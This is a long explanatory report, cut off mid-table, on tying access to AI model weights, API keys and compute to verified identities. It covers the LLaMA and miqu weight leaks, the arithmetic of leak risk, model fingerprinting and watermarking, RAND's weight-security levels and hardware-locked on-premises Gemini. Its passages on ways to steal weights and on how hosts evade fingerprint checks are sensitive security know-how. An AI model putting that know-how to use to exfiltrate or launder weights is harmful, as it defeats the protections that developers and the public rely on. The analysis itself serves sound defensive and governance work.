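# Access to frontier AI model weights, API keys and compute: tied to a verified identity or transferable

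## What it means to tie access to identity

An airline prints the passenger's name on a ticket and checks it against a passport. Nobody else can fly on that ticket, and a passenger who loses it can usually get another. A banknote carries no name, so whoever holds it can spend it, and an owner who drops it has lost the money.

Access to a frontier AI system (one of the most capable models of its time) can be identity-bound or transferable. Identity-bound access is access that the provider intends to work only for a known person, organisation or machine. Transferable access is access that the holder (the person, organisation or machine the provider granted it to) can pass to someone else, who can then use it without the provider's consent. Access can be both, because the first definition depends on what the provider intends and the second on what the holder can do. For example, a key issued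 to one named customer under terms that forbid sharing may still work for someone who steals it.

The distinction is much older than frontier AI. In their tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder separated list-oriented systems, where each protected object has a list of permitted users, from ticket-oriented systems, where each user holds a set of unforgeable tickets. The system accepts a ticket as proof that whoever presents it has permission, so these tickets work like banknotes rather than airline tickets. Central banks considering digital cash face the same choice. *The technology of retail central bank digital currency* (2020), from the Bank for International Settlements, compares accounts that tie ownership to an identity with digital tokens, which the central bank would honour for anyone who can show knowledge of a secret value.

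### Weights, keys and compute

Model weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model with ordinary software and enough hardware. A holder can pass the weights on by copying the file and still keep the original, so the number of holders can grow, and the developer cannot delete copies on other people's disks. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) notes that, in general, whoever shares information cannot take it back later and has no guarantee that a chosen group of recipients will keep it to themselves.

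With an API (application programming interface), the customer's program sends requests to a model on the provider's machines, and the weights stay there. An API key is a secret string that the program sends with each request to show that the key's owner may use the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that each key belongs to a user account and that the provider uses it to monitor usage and manage billing. The holder can pass on a key by sending the string, or pass on an account by sharing the login. In both cases the holder keeps access, but the new user's requests are billed to the holder and count toward any usage limit. Because every request goes to the provider's servers, the provider can later end access it has granted, which is called revocation. Cancelling a key disables all copies of it at once.

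Compute means the chips that train and run models, or hours of use on those chips. It is a rival good, meaning that one party's use prevents another's at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts it with a research paper, which readers can keep copying at almost no cost after the original website has taken it down. A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out, for example by disconnecting it. Someone who sells a chip no longer has it, and a customer who lets a stranger use a rented machine gives up those hours. Revocation depends on where the hardware sits. A cloud company can close an account and put the machines to other work, but a manufacturer that has sold a chip cannot cut off the buyer unless it built in a way to do so.

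An API key can be copied as easily as a weights file, but each use of it runs on the provider's chips and leaves less capacity for other users. The provider meters that use, so a stolen key can show up as an unexplained bill. The developer gets no such signal when stolen weights run on someone else's hardware.

### From controlled interfaces to degrees of access

Shevlane's chapter called the API approach "structured access", meaning a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. The idea relies on weights being both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane wanted two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a version without them.

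Shevlane thinks withholding part of the information is a poor substitute, because no partial release tells users enough for the good uses but too little for the bad. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and had full use of it. Shevlane also considered controls on software that runs on the user's own machine, such as licence keys and weights that perform well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. He expected these local controls to be harder to make work than controls on cloud services.

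Under structured access, a developer can tie use to an identity but does not necessarily do so. If an interface admits anyone with an email address, the developer can still filter requests and block accounts, but knows very little about who is behind them.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability (whether a developer has released a component) from accessibility (whether people can use it in practice), a distinction that the labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse to capture. Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and cost), technical usability (interfaces and the skill they require) and utility (for example, which languages a model handles well). The paper compares four leading models of early 2025. Anyone who met Meta's licence terms could download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at about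 $25,000 each, even in a reduced-precision form. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights but sold access at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. GPT-4 was therefore more accessible to a student with a laptop, even though it was the closed model. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked an audience who used language models through a text box and who hosted one themselves, and far fewer people raised their hands for hosting.

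Hardware requirements can fall, though. Solaiman and colleagues point to small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model (a distilled model is trained to imitate a larger one) that ran on a personal computer. Cost also screens people by wealth, which is a poor proxy for intent. On the question of identity, the framework adds that the same weights can reach people by several routes. A hosting company that offers Llama behind a login can authenticate and block users, but only the owner of a private server controls a copy of the same weights running there.

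### The four links of a bound design

Tying access to an identity takes four separate pieces of work, and a provider can do some of them carefully and neglect the rest.

**Identity proofing** is checking that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an applicant gives evidence of identity to the body that issues credentials, at one of three levels of assurance. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking, adds questions about ownership and purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, with developers or a third party verifying an organisation's legal status, assessing its internal security and running background checks on the staff who would use the model. Ordinary API customers face much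 lighter checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that all four identify accounts and trace requests to them, which falls short of full KYC. Some programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, sort users into tiers by identity.

**Authentication at login** links the person at the keyboard to an account. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as proof that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to the account. The service infers identity from possession, so a friend who knows the password can also pass the check. After login, the user's software presents a session secret instead of repeating the check. An attacker who takes over the session can pose as the user until it ends or the service asks for proof again.

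**Binding of each request** matters because programs usually attach a credential to every request instead of logging in as people do. This is commonly a bearer credential, which the server accepts from anyone who presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, states that anyone who has a token can use it without proving they hold a cryptographic key, and that tokens must therefore be protected from disclosure in storage and in transit. An ordinary API key has the same weakness. A sender-constrained token removes much of it by requiring proof that the sender also holds a particular private key.

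**Control over what the holder does for others** is the hardest of the four. Delegation means that a holder grants some or all of its access to another person or program. Much of it is ordinary business, such as when a company builds an app on a model or a user sets an AI agent to work. But a verified customer with a well-guarded key can also relay strangers' requests, which reach the provider under the customer's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market of "shadow APIs" in which the intermediary uses its own key, not the buyer's, to access the provider. Official terms forbid the resale of keys, but the terms by themselves don't stop the server from accepting these requests.

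Delegated access can still be traced to a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal on liability for AI agents, would have every action signed with a particular key or token, so that investigators could trace it through the chain of delegation to a human principal. A company could also cancel the token on one stolen laptop without interrupting other employees' access. But a provider must be able to verify the chain, and *AI Identity* (2026) identifies the lack of a deployed standard for verifying multi-step delegation as the central gap in accountability.

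The tie between access and identity is only as secure as its weakest step. If a provider checks a customer's passport and then issues a bearer key, anyone who steals the key can use it without a passport, and the provider's log records the victim as the user. Better keys do not help if the account belongs to a shell company, and neither precaution stops a customer from renting out access by the hour. Ansari rated one mechanism, account identity and request tracing, against twelve combinations of an adversary's capability and role, and found it adequate in two, partial in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in six. These are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only seven of the study's twenty mechanisms, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The broader finding, that none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, deserves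 more.

### What each design offers

Binding access to an identity can deter misuse, because users know that the provider can connect their requests to their legal name. If they misuse the system anyway, the provider can trace the requests and revoke their access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply this to cloud computing, with providers logging use against unique identities and refusing unverified users above a set threshold. Binding also lets a provider distinguish a hospital's security team from a stranger, so it may give the team a capability that it would otherwise have to withhold from everyone. It also protects users, since a provider can restore a lost account to its owner. The BIS paper counts the lack of such protection among the severe drawbacks of digital tokens, because users who fail to keep their private key secret risk losing their funds.

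Transferable access is faster because nobody has to wait for approval. It also requires no documents, which matters for privacy. Solaiman and colleagues note that eligibility checks require collecting personal data, and that monitoring an API raises fears of surveillance, especially where users submit sensitive material. Holders of transferable access can hand work to a colleague or a program without asking permission, and can resell access they do not need. Resale reaches people whom the official channel leaves out. *Real Money, Fake Models* points out that researchers in China submit large numbers of papers to the main AI conferences, while providers restrict API access there and set prices with companies in mind. People who run their own copy of a model do not depend on a gatekeeper. They can keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without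 notice.

Shevlane gave two replies to the objection that controlled access concentrates power in the developers. First, giving everyone the software lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Second, wide availability does not necessarily help the weak most, just as selling handcuffs to the public does not spread the power to make arrests. Governments or independent bodies could also set the rules of access instead of the developer. These are sound replies to the claim that open release equalises power by itself, but they are less help to a legitimate user whom a developer turns away before any such outside body exists.

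How the balance falls depends a good deal on the thing that changes hands. The same questions apply to every case, from leaked weights to rented chips:

- Did the provider grant weights, a key or account, or compute?
- Which of the four links did it enforce, and which did it leave to trust?
- What could a holder pass on, and what did the holder give up by doing so?
- Whom did the binding keep out, and who found a way round it?
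- What did legitimate users pay in time, privacy or lost access?
- Could the provider still revoke access once something had gone wrong, or had copies already spread?

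## How Meta's LLaMA weights leaked from approved holders

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file). Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their best models only through a website or an API, but Meta offered researchers the weights themselves. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run large models, and that this held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or outperformed much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, in benchmark tests.

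Researchers had to apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights. Meta said it would decide case by case, and it invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. The licence was noncommercial and focused on research. Meta described these terms as a way to prevent misuse.

The arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent, a download in which people fetching a file also send pieces of it to each other. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that download instructions soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and that some 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

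A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. The spokesperson did not say who had leaked the files. Meta also sent takedown requests under US copyright law, but these could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread and called the company's protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines.

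In their letter, the senators gave little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. They mentioned people who used the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that was taken offline after giving false and troubling answers. Their more serious examples, pornographic deepfakes and phishing, involved the image generator Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's ChatGPT, a closed model. They made a stronger argument when they said that a company can update and control a central model after abuse comes to light, which nobody can do for files that are already public. They also conceded that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

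### Why approval did not bind the copies

Meta built only identity proofing, one of the four links in a bound design. It checked applicants before they downloaded the files. After that, the model ran without a login and sent no requests to Meta, so Meta could not authenticate users or notice new ones. The licence was meant to control use after download, but it relied on the promises of the people who had accepted it, and strangers who followed the link on 4chan had made no such promise.

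The restrictions therefore mainly affected people who obeyed them, such as companies that wanted to build products on LLaMA but respected its licence. A spammer who downloaded the torrent could use the model freely. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". He slightly overstated the access, since the largest version needed expensive hardware and adapting any version to a harmful task took some skill. Far more people could run the smallest version.

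If Meta had kept the weights on its own machines, as the senators suggested, it could have revoked researchers' access, but it would also have limited the research it wanted to encourage. Researchers can study a model's answers by sending it questions, but they need the weights, or an unusually permissive interface, to examine its internal workings or retrain it.

### The arithmetic of copying and leaking

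Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes. Transferring it takes about 17 minutes at one gigabit per second, or just under three hours on a household line of 100 megabits per second. The 7-billion-parameter model is only 14 gigabytes and takes less than two minutes at the faster speed. People can shrink the files by quantisation, which stores each number with less precision. At half a byte per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 33 gigabytes.

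If everyone with the 130-gigabyte file sends it to one new person every 17 minutes, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or just under three hours. Real downloads are less orderly, but a torrent works the same way because each downloader adds capacity for the next.

The developer's main protection is thus that nobody leaks in the first place, and this gets harder as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of n holders leaks within a year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given holder does not leak is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

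1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for three values of p, all of them purely illustrative.

| Holders | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.1%, sharing weights with ten holders carries a leak risk of about 1% a year, but with 1,000 holders a leak within a year is more likely than not. To keep the yearly risk for 1,000 holders below 5%, p would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Risk also accumulates over time, so 100 holders over ten years carry the same risk as 1,000 holders over one year.

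It is doubtful that holders leak independently. Researchers share university networks, storage services and software, and one break-in could expose many copies at once. If leaks cluster, a year with at least one leak is less likely for the same average p. For example, if nobody leaks in half of all years and each holder leaks with probability 0.2% in the other half, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 holders falls from 63% to 43%. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or no one does, the chance is 0.1% however many holders there are.

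Other departures from the formula raise the risk. If two careless holders each have a 50% chance of leaking and the other 998 have none, the average among 1,000 holders is again 0.1%, but the chance of a leak is 75%. People in a larger group may also be more tempted to leak because the culprit is harder to find, in which case p rises with n. And when the holder is an institution, the risk may depend on how many of its staff can access the file.

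LLaMA leaked after one week, which suggests that each holder's chance of leaking the weights was higher than 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of a leak among 1,000 holders in any given week is only about 2%. For that chance to reach 50%, each holder would need about a 3.5% chance of leaking the weights per year. One leak is too little evidence for a precise estimate, and the calculation also depends on how many people Meta had approved.

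The formula measures only whether any copy leaks, because the first leak does nearly all the damage. If one of 1,000 holders leaks the model, anyone who wants it can get it, however well the other 999 guard their copies. RAND, a US research organisation, observes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

### The miqu leak and the case for tracing

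A developer that cannot undo a leak might still find out who was responsible. People who expect to be caught are less likely to leak, so tracing could lower p, each holder's yearly chance of leaking. A tenfold drop, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would cut the yearly risk of a leak among 1,000 holders from 63% to 9.5%.

A leak at the French company Mistral showed some limits of this idea. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that it performed remarkably well, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Many suspected that it came from Mistral, perhaps as a publicity stunt.

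Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

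Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee but did not say that the watermark had helped Mistral find the source. Mistral had only a few customers, so it may not have needed the watermark. The leaker appeared to face few public consequences. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder found no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already had better models. A company whose newest model had leaked would have had more reason to pursue the leaker, but would have been no more likely to get the file back.

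The case also shows why a short list of holders is less safe than the formula makes it look. Mistral had chosen its customers, and each was a company with something to lose from a leak. But the leak came from a customer's employee, who may not have felt bound by the company's promise.

### How well marks on each copy survive

Researchers have since tried to make tracing more dependable by giving every holder a slightly different copy. In one common method, the developer trains each copy to give unusual answers to its own set of secret questions. When a suspicious service appears online, the developer can ask the questions through its public interface and see which holder's answers come back. Researchers call each question-and-answer pair a fingerprint.

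A copy needs many fingerprints, because a service that learns of one can filter it out. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred before the model got noticeably worse. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) used fingerprint answers that were sensible but uncommon, so that training disturbed the model less. This method added 24,576 fingerprints to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without significantly reducing its performance.

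They then fine-tuned the marked model, meaning that they trained it further on other data, as a new owner might do for perfectly ordinary reasons. When they had inserted 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived. That is easily enough, as their bound on false accusations shows. If each answer comes from the k most suitable uncommon words, M is the number of fingerprints and the developer requires m matches, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

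exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, as in the paper's experiments, and 60% of the answers matching, the bound for ten fingerprints is about 24%, which is too high to prove much. For 8,192 fingerprints, it is far below one in a trillion. A developer that starts with enough fingerprints can therefore lose many of them and still be sure of its identification.

Collusion is harder to withstand, because if no two copies share a fingerprint, holders who compare their copies can notice where the answers differ and avoid being identified. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore gave each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. Some fingerprints then appear in all the colluders' copies, so comparing them doesn't expose those fingerprints, and the developer looks for the copy whose fingerprints best match the answers. In a test with 2,048 copies and three colluders, each copy carried a given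 fingerprint with probability 0.243, so all three colluders would share about 29 fingerprints on average from a pool of 2,048. The method identified at least one colluder almost every time once the pool was larger than about 2,000.

The number of fingerprints needed for a guarantee grows slowly with the number of copies but very fast with the number of colluders. For K colluders it is proportional to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, which is 32 for two, 648 for three and 16,384 for four. Nasery and colleagues think large coalitions are unlikely because running K models for every question costs a service K times as much. This is a fair point about commercial services, but it is less reassuring about people who blend their copies into one file and publish it, since they pay for the blending only once. *Scalable Fingerprinting* leaves the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work, though a determined leaker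 could well use both.

Studies of blending have had mixed results. *BlackCATT* (2026) looked at federated learning, where participants train a model together and each holds a copy. It found that putting a different mark in each copy failed when participants averaged their copies, but that marks trained to resist collusion worked much better. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) designed marks for models that send each word fragment to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A secret phrase changes which sub-networks the model uses, and the pattern forms a code that identifies the holder.

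Their method also avoids a separate training run for each copy. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each copy. A code with eight positions and six possible symbols at each needs 48 add-ons and allows about 1.7 million combinations, although fewer are usable if the code must resist collusion. Liu and colleagues report that they identified the right holder in up to 100% of cases when they could inspect the weights, and in at least 98.8% when they could see only the model's output probabilities. They also claim that the method resists holders averaging their copies together, up to a number of holders that the developer sets in advance. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also avoids training for each holder, by generating the change to the weights from a text description that can include a user's ID. The computing needed to mark copies is therefore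 no longer much of an obstacle.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes and found that a malicious host could evade all or most checks while keeping the model useful. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a different kind of mark, watermarks in a model's ordinary text, and found that fine-tuning weakened them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method still caught 43% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, but only 17% after 1,500 steps.

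Even if a mark survives, it shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If a thief takes the file from a university's server, the mark points to the university. In *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for models that monitor interference with satellite navigation, the issuer also keeps every marked copy, so a leak by the issuer looks the same as a leak by the recipient. A developer that wants to hold someone liable will also need access logs and other evidence. Tracing may deter an over-enthusiastic employee, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

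### What weight security now aims at

The alternative is to give very few people access to the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords and bribes to armed break-ins. It set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

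| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep sensitive data inside the organisation and log access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Store weights only on servers and track copies on the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Let authorised users reach weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult |
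| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolate the storage and limit its output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the storage off from outside networks and supervise everyone who has access |

Sending weights to outside researchers, as Meta did, conflicts with the first measure in the table. The employee who leaked miqu was an insider, a threat that the scale addresses only from SL3 upward. Many of the experts wanted laboratories to give insider threats higher priority, but they disagreed on how many people should have access to weights. Some said a laboratory could not be secure unless it cut the number to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. In the simple formula, 30 people at p = 0.1% carry a yearly risk of about 3%, compared with 63% for 1,000. Better interfaces reduce the conflict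 between security and access by letting staff work with the model without being able to copy it.

Limiting the output rate slows the copying of weights, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND estimated that frontier models already took up terabytes. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The experts also disagreed about these limits: some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

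In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was not possible at the time. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models that are already trained, and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. The facilities would have one-way data links, fixed software and tight limits on physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use, so a company that serves millions of customers over the internet could not simply move its business into one.

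Buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan, so a laboratory that wants SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 has to begin well before then. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, members of the RAND team called for a national effort to reach SL5. Laboratories have claimed much weaker protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, but not against the most sophisticated state operations.

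Securing the weights file also leaves other ways to copy a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. A rival can also train its own model on answers from an API, without access to the weights.

### The case for weights that people can pass on

Some benefits of LLaMA's release, such as privacy, required only that researchers have a local copy, while others required that they be free to pass it on. Liu and colleagues note that companies run models on their own servers to keep sensitive data in-house, and that this has become much cheaper. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each word fragment, and it runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A hospital can run such a model without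 sending patient records to anyone. It does not need the right to share the model with other hospitals, so weights locked to approved hardware could in principle also meet its needs.

Independent research depends on sharing. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model wants others to check the result on the same weights, and may want to publish an altered version. Under LLaMA's original terms, each of those others had to get Meta's approval first. Some would have been refused, and a critic of the company had reason to wonder whether her application would be judged fairly. Only transferable weights remove the need for approval entirely, but they also remove the protection that vetting can offer.

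The value of that protection depends partly on how long it would last without a leak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a leak mostly makes ordinary capabilities public a few months early. Those months can still matter, for example to companies that need to fix their software before attackers get a model that is good at finding flaws. The average lag is also a poor guide to any one dangerous capability, which open developers might reach later or choose not to release. Export controls on weights have a similar limit, because they can slow the transfer of a closed model but cannot recall one that is already public.

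Some developers no longer try to control who holds the weights and instead put conditions on the largest users. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use but required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly also set special terms for large hosts of its GLM-5.3 model.

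Conditions like these are easier to enforce than LLaMA's noncommercial licence was, because large hosts are few, advertise their services, and have assets that a court can reach. The developer can also check which model a public service runs by sending it secret questions, as Nasery and colleagues propose for models released under restricted licences. Each question may work only once, because using it as evidence can reveal it to other hosts. The method suits a developer that wants to be paid by a cloud company, but it does not help against a fraudster who runs the model on his own machine, where the developer cannot question it.

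## Gemini on customers' servers, with weights locked to approved hardware

Some organisations have to keep their data on their own premises because of regulation or secrecy, or because there is too much of it to move. In April 2025 Google announced that these organisations would be able to run Gemini, its main family of proprietary models, in their own data centres. Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that until then they had to make do with open-source models and often assemble the system themselves. Shirodkar leads Google Distributed Cloud, the product through which Google manages hardware and software at a customer's site. It comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks.

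Google released the air-gapped version of Gemini for general use in August 2025 and the connected version as a preview. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* listed several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers.

Accounts differ slightly on which hardware Gemini supports. Google first promised Gemini on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). At the August release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported support for both Blackwell and the older Hopper generation. But in April 2026 NVIDIA still described Gemini on Blackwell as a preview, and for the connected version Google Cloud specifies a Dell server with eight H200s, which are Hopper chips.

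Most of the companies' public promises concern the customer's data. On the weights, Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* reported only that model owners can protect against unauthorised access or tampering. NVIDIA goes further in its general blueprint for such installations, claiming that the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights on a customer's premises. The blueprint explains how this works, though Google's own key service may differ in detail.

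### How the key reaches the model

The method relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program and its data from everyone else on the machine, including the administrator. Google uses Intel's version for the main processor and NVIDIA's for the GPUs. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the server. Cloud customers usually use this protection to keep their data from the company that runs the servers, but here it also keeps Google's model from the customer.

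NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out these steps:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. The operator of the customer's server starts that software in a confidential virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The machine returns an attestation, a signed statement from its chips about what hardware and software they are running. The statement includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
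4. The verifier compares the attestation with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware (the software built into a device), altered programs and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to take requests.

The signature in the third step is hard to fake because NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and the computer's software never has access to that key.

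A customer can copy the encrypted file as easily as people copied LLaMA's weights, but the copies are useless without the key. The provider therefore has to guard the key and the memory of the running machine instead of the file. In one respect the key is harder to guard than the file, because it is tiny. Output limits can delay the theft of a weights file for months, but a typical 32-byte key would get through in well under a thousandth of a second even at one megabit per second. Changing the key later does not protect old copies, because someone who keeps today's encrypted file and obtains today's key in five years can still open it.

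The provider can revoke access by disabling the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* specifies that the model then fails to decrypt at its next start. However, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time check at startup, so a machine already in use could keep running the model until it restarts. NVIDIA's blueprint also puts the key service on the customer's premises. At an air-gapped site, the provider cannot reach that service over a network, so revocation may depend on the customer's cooperation.

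### A lock on the machine, not on the user

Google knows which organisation bought the system, and for the connected version it also collects the servers' service tags. The attestation shows that the machine is of an approved kind and runs approved software. None of this identifies the person using the model. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer decides who may use the model, what they may send to it and which logs to keep. Anyone the customer's login admits can get answers, including someone with a stolen password.

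In NVIDIA's design, the provider does not see prompts or answers, which is much of the appeal for a hospital or a ministry. The provider therefore cannot notice a fraud campaign and close the account, as it could with a hosted model. SiliconANGLE reported that Google includes tools for detecting harmful content. These may help a customer detect misuse by its own staff, but they are less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model.

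The customer could also run Gemini for outsiders. Some intermediaries, such as the hosting company Cirrascale, openly offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud to their own clients. Secret resale would be harder for Google to detect on a customer's servers than on its own, but the capacity of eight GPUs limits how much a customer could resell.

In Shevlane's terms, Google keeps control over modification and reproduction of the model but gives the customer most of the control over its use. Google still keeps much more control than Meta did over LLaMA, which people could download and retrain to remove its limits. Customers cannot do this with Gemini because they cannot read its weights, a restriction that also prevents researchers from studying how the model works inside.

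### What the protection costs in speed

In confidential mode, calculations inside the GPU run at normal speed, but moving data and commands between the main processor and the GPU, or from one GPU to another, takes longer. The main processor sends the GPU many commands for every word fragment the model writes. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that sending one command took about 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a simplified model that needed about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with a single command, the step took only 4% longer.

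The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested newer Blackwell chips. Confidential mode increased the delay per word fragment by about 1% with software adapted to it, but by over 100% with unadapted software that was serving few users at once. Both pairs of authors work at companies whose business is confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable, but they published unfavorable results too.

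On the H200, the chip in Google's specification, *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a proportionally smaller performance penalty with longer inputs and more of them handled together, because the GPU then spent more of its time calculating. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single older GPU from Google Cloud and found that users waited 22–28% longer for the first word fragment. The larger of their two models also reached its capacity limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

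Loading a model is slow too, since the weights have to cross an encrypted link. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) measured a large slowdown when one GPU kept swapping different models in and out of memory. A customer that runs the same Gemini model all day would rarely face this delay.

The table shows how much throughput (work done per second) each group lost by turning on confidential mode. Wang's and Martínez Ibarra's groups reported the loss as a percentage of the slower speed, so their figures have been converted here to a percentage of normal speed.

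| Source | GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
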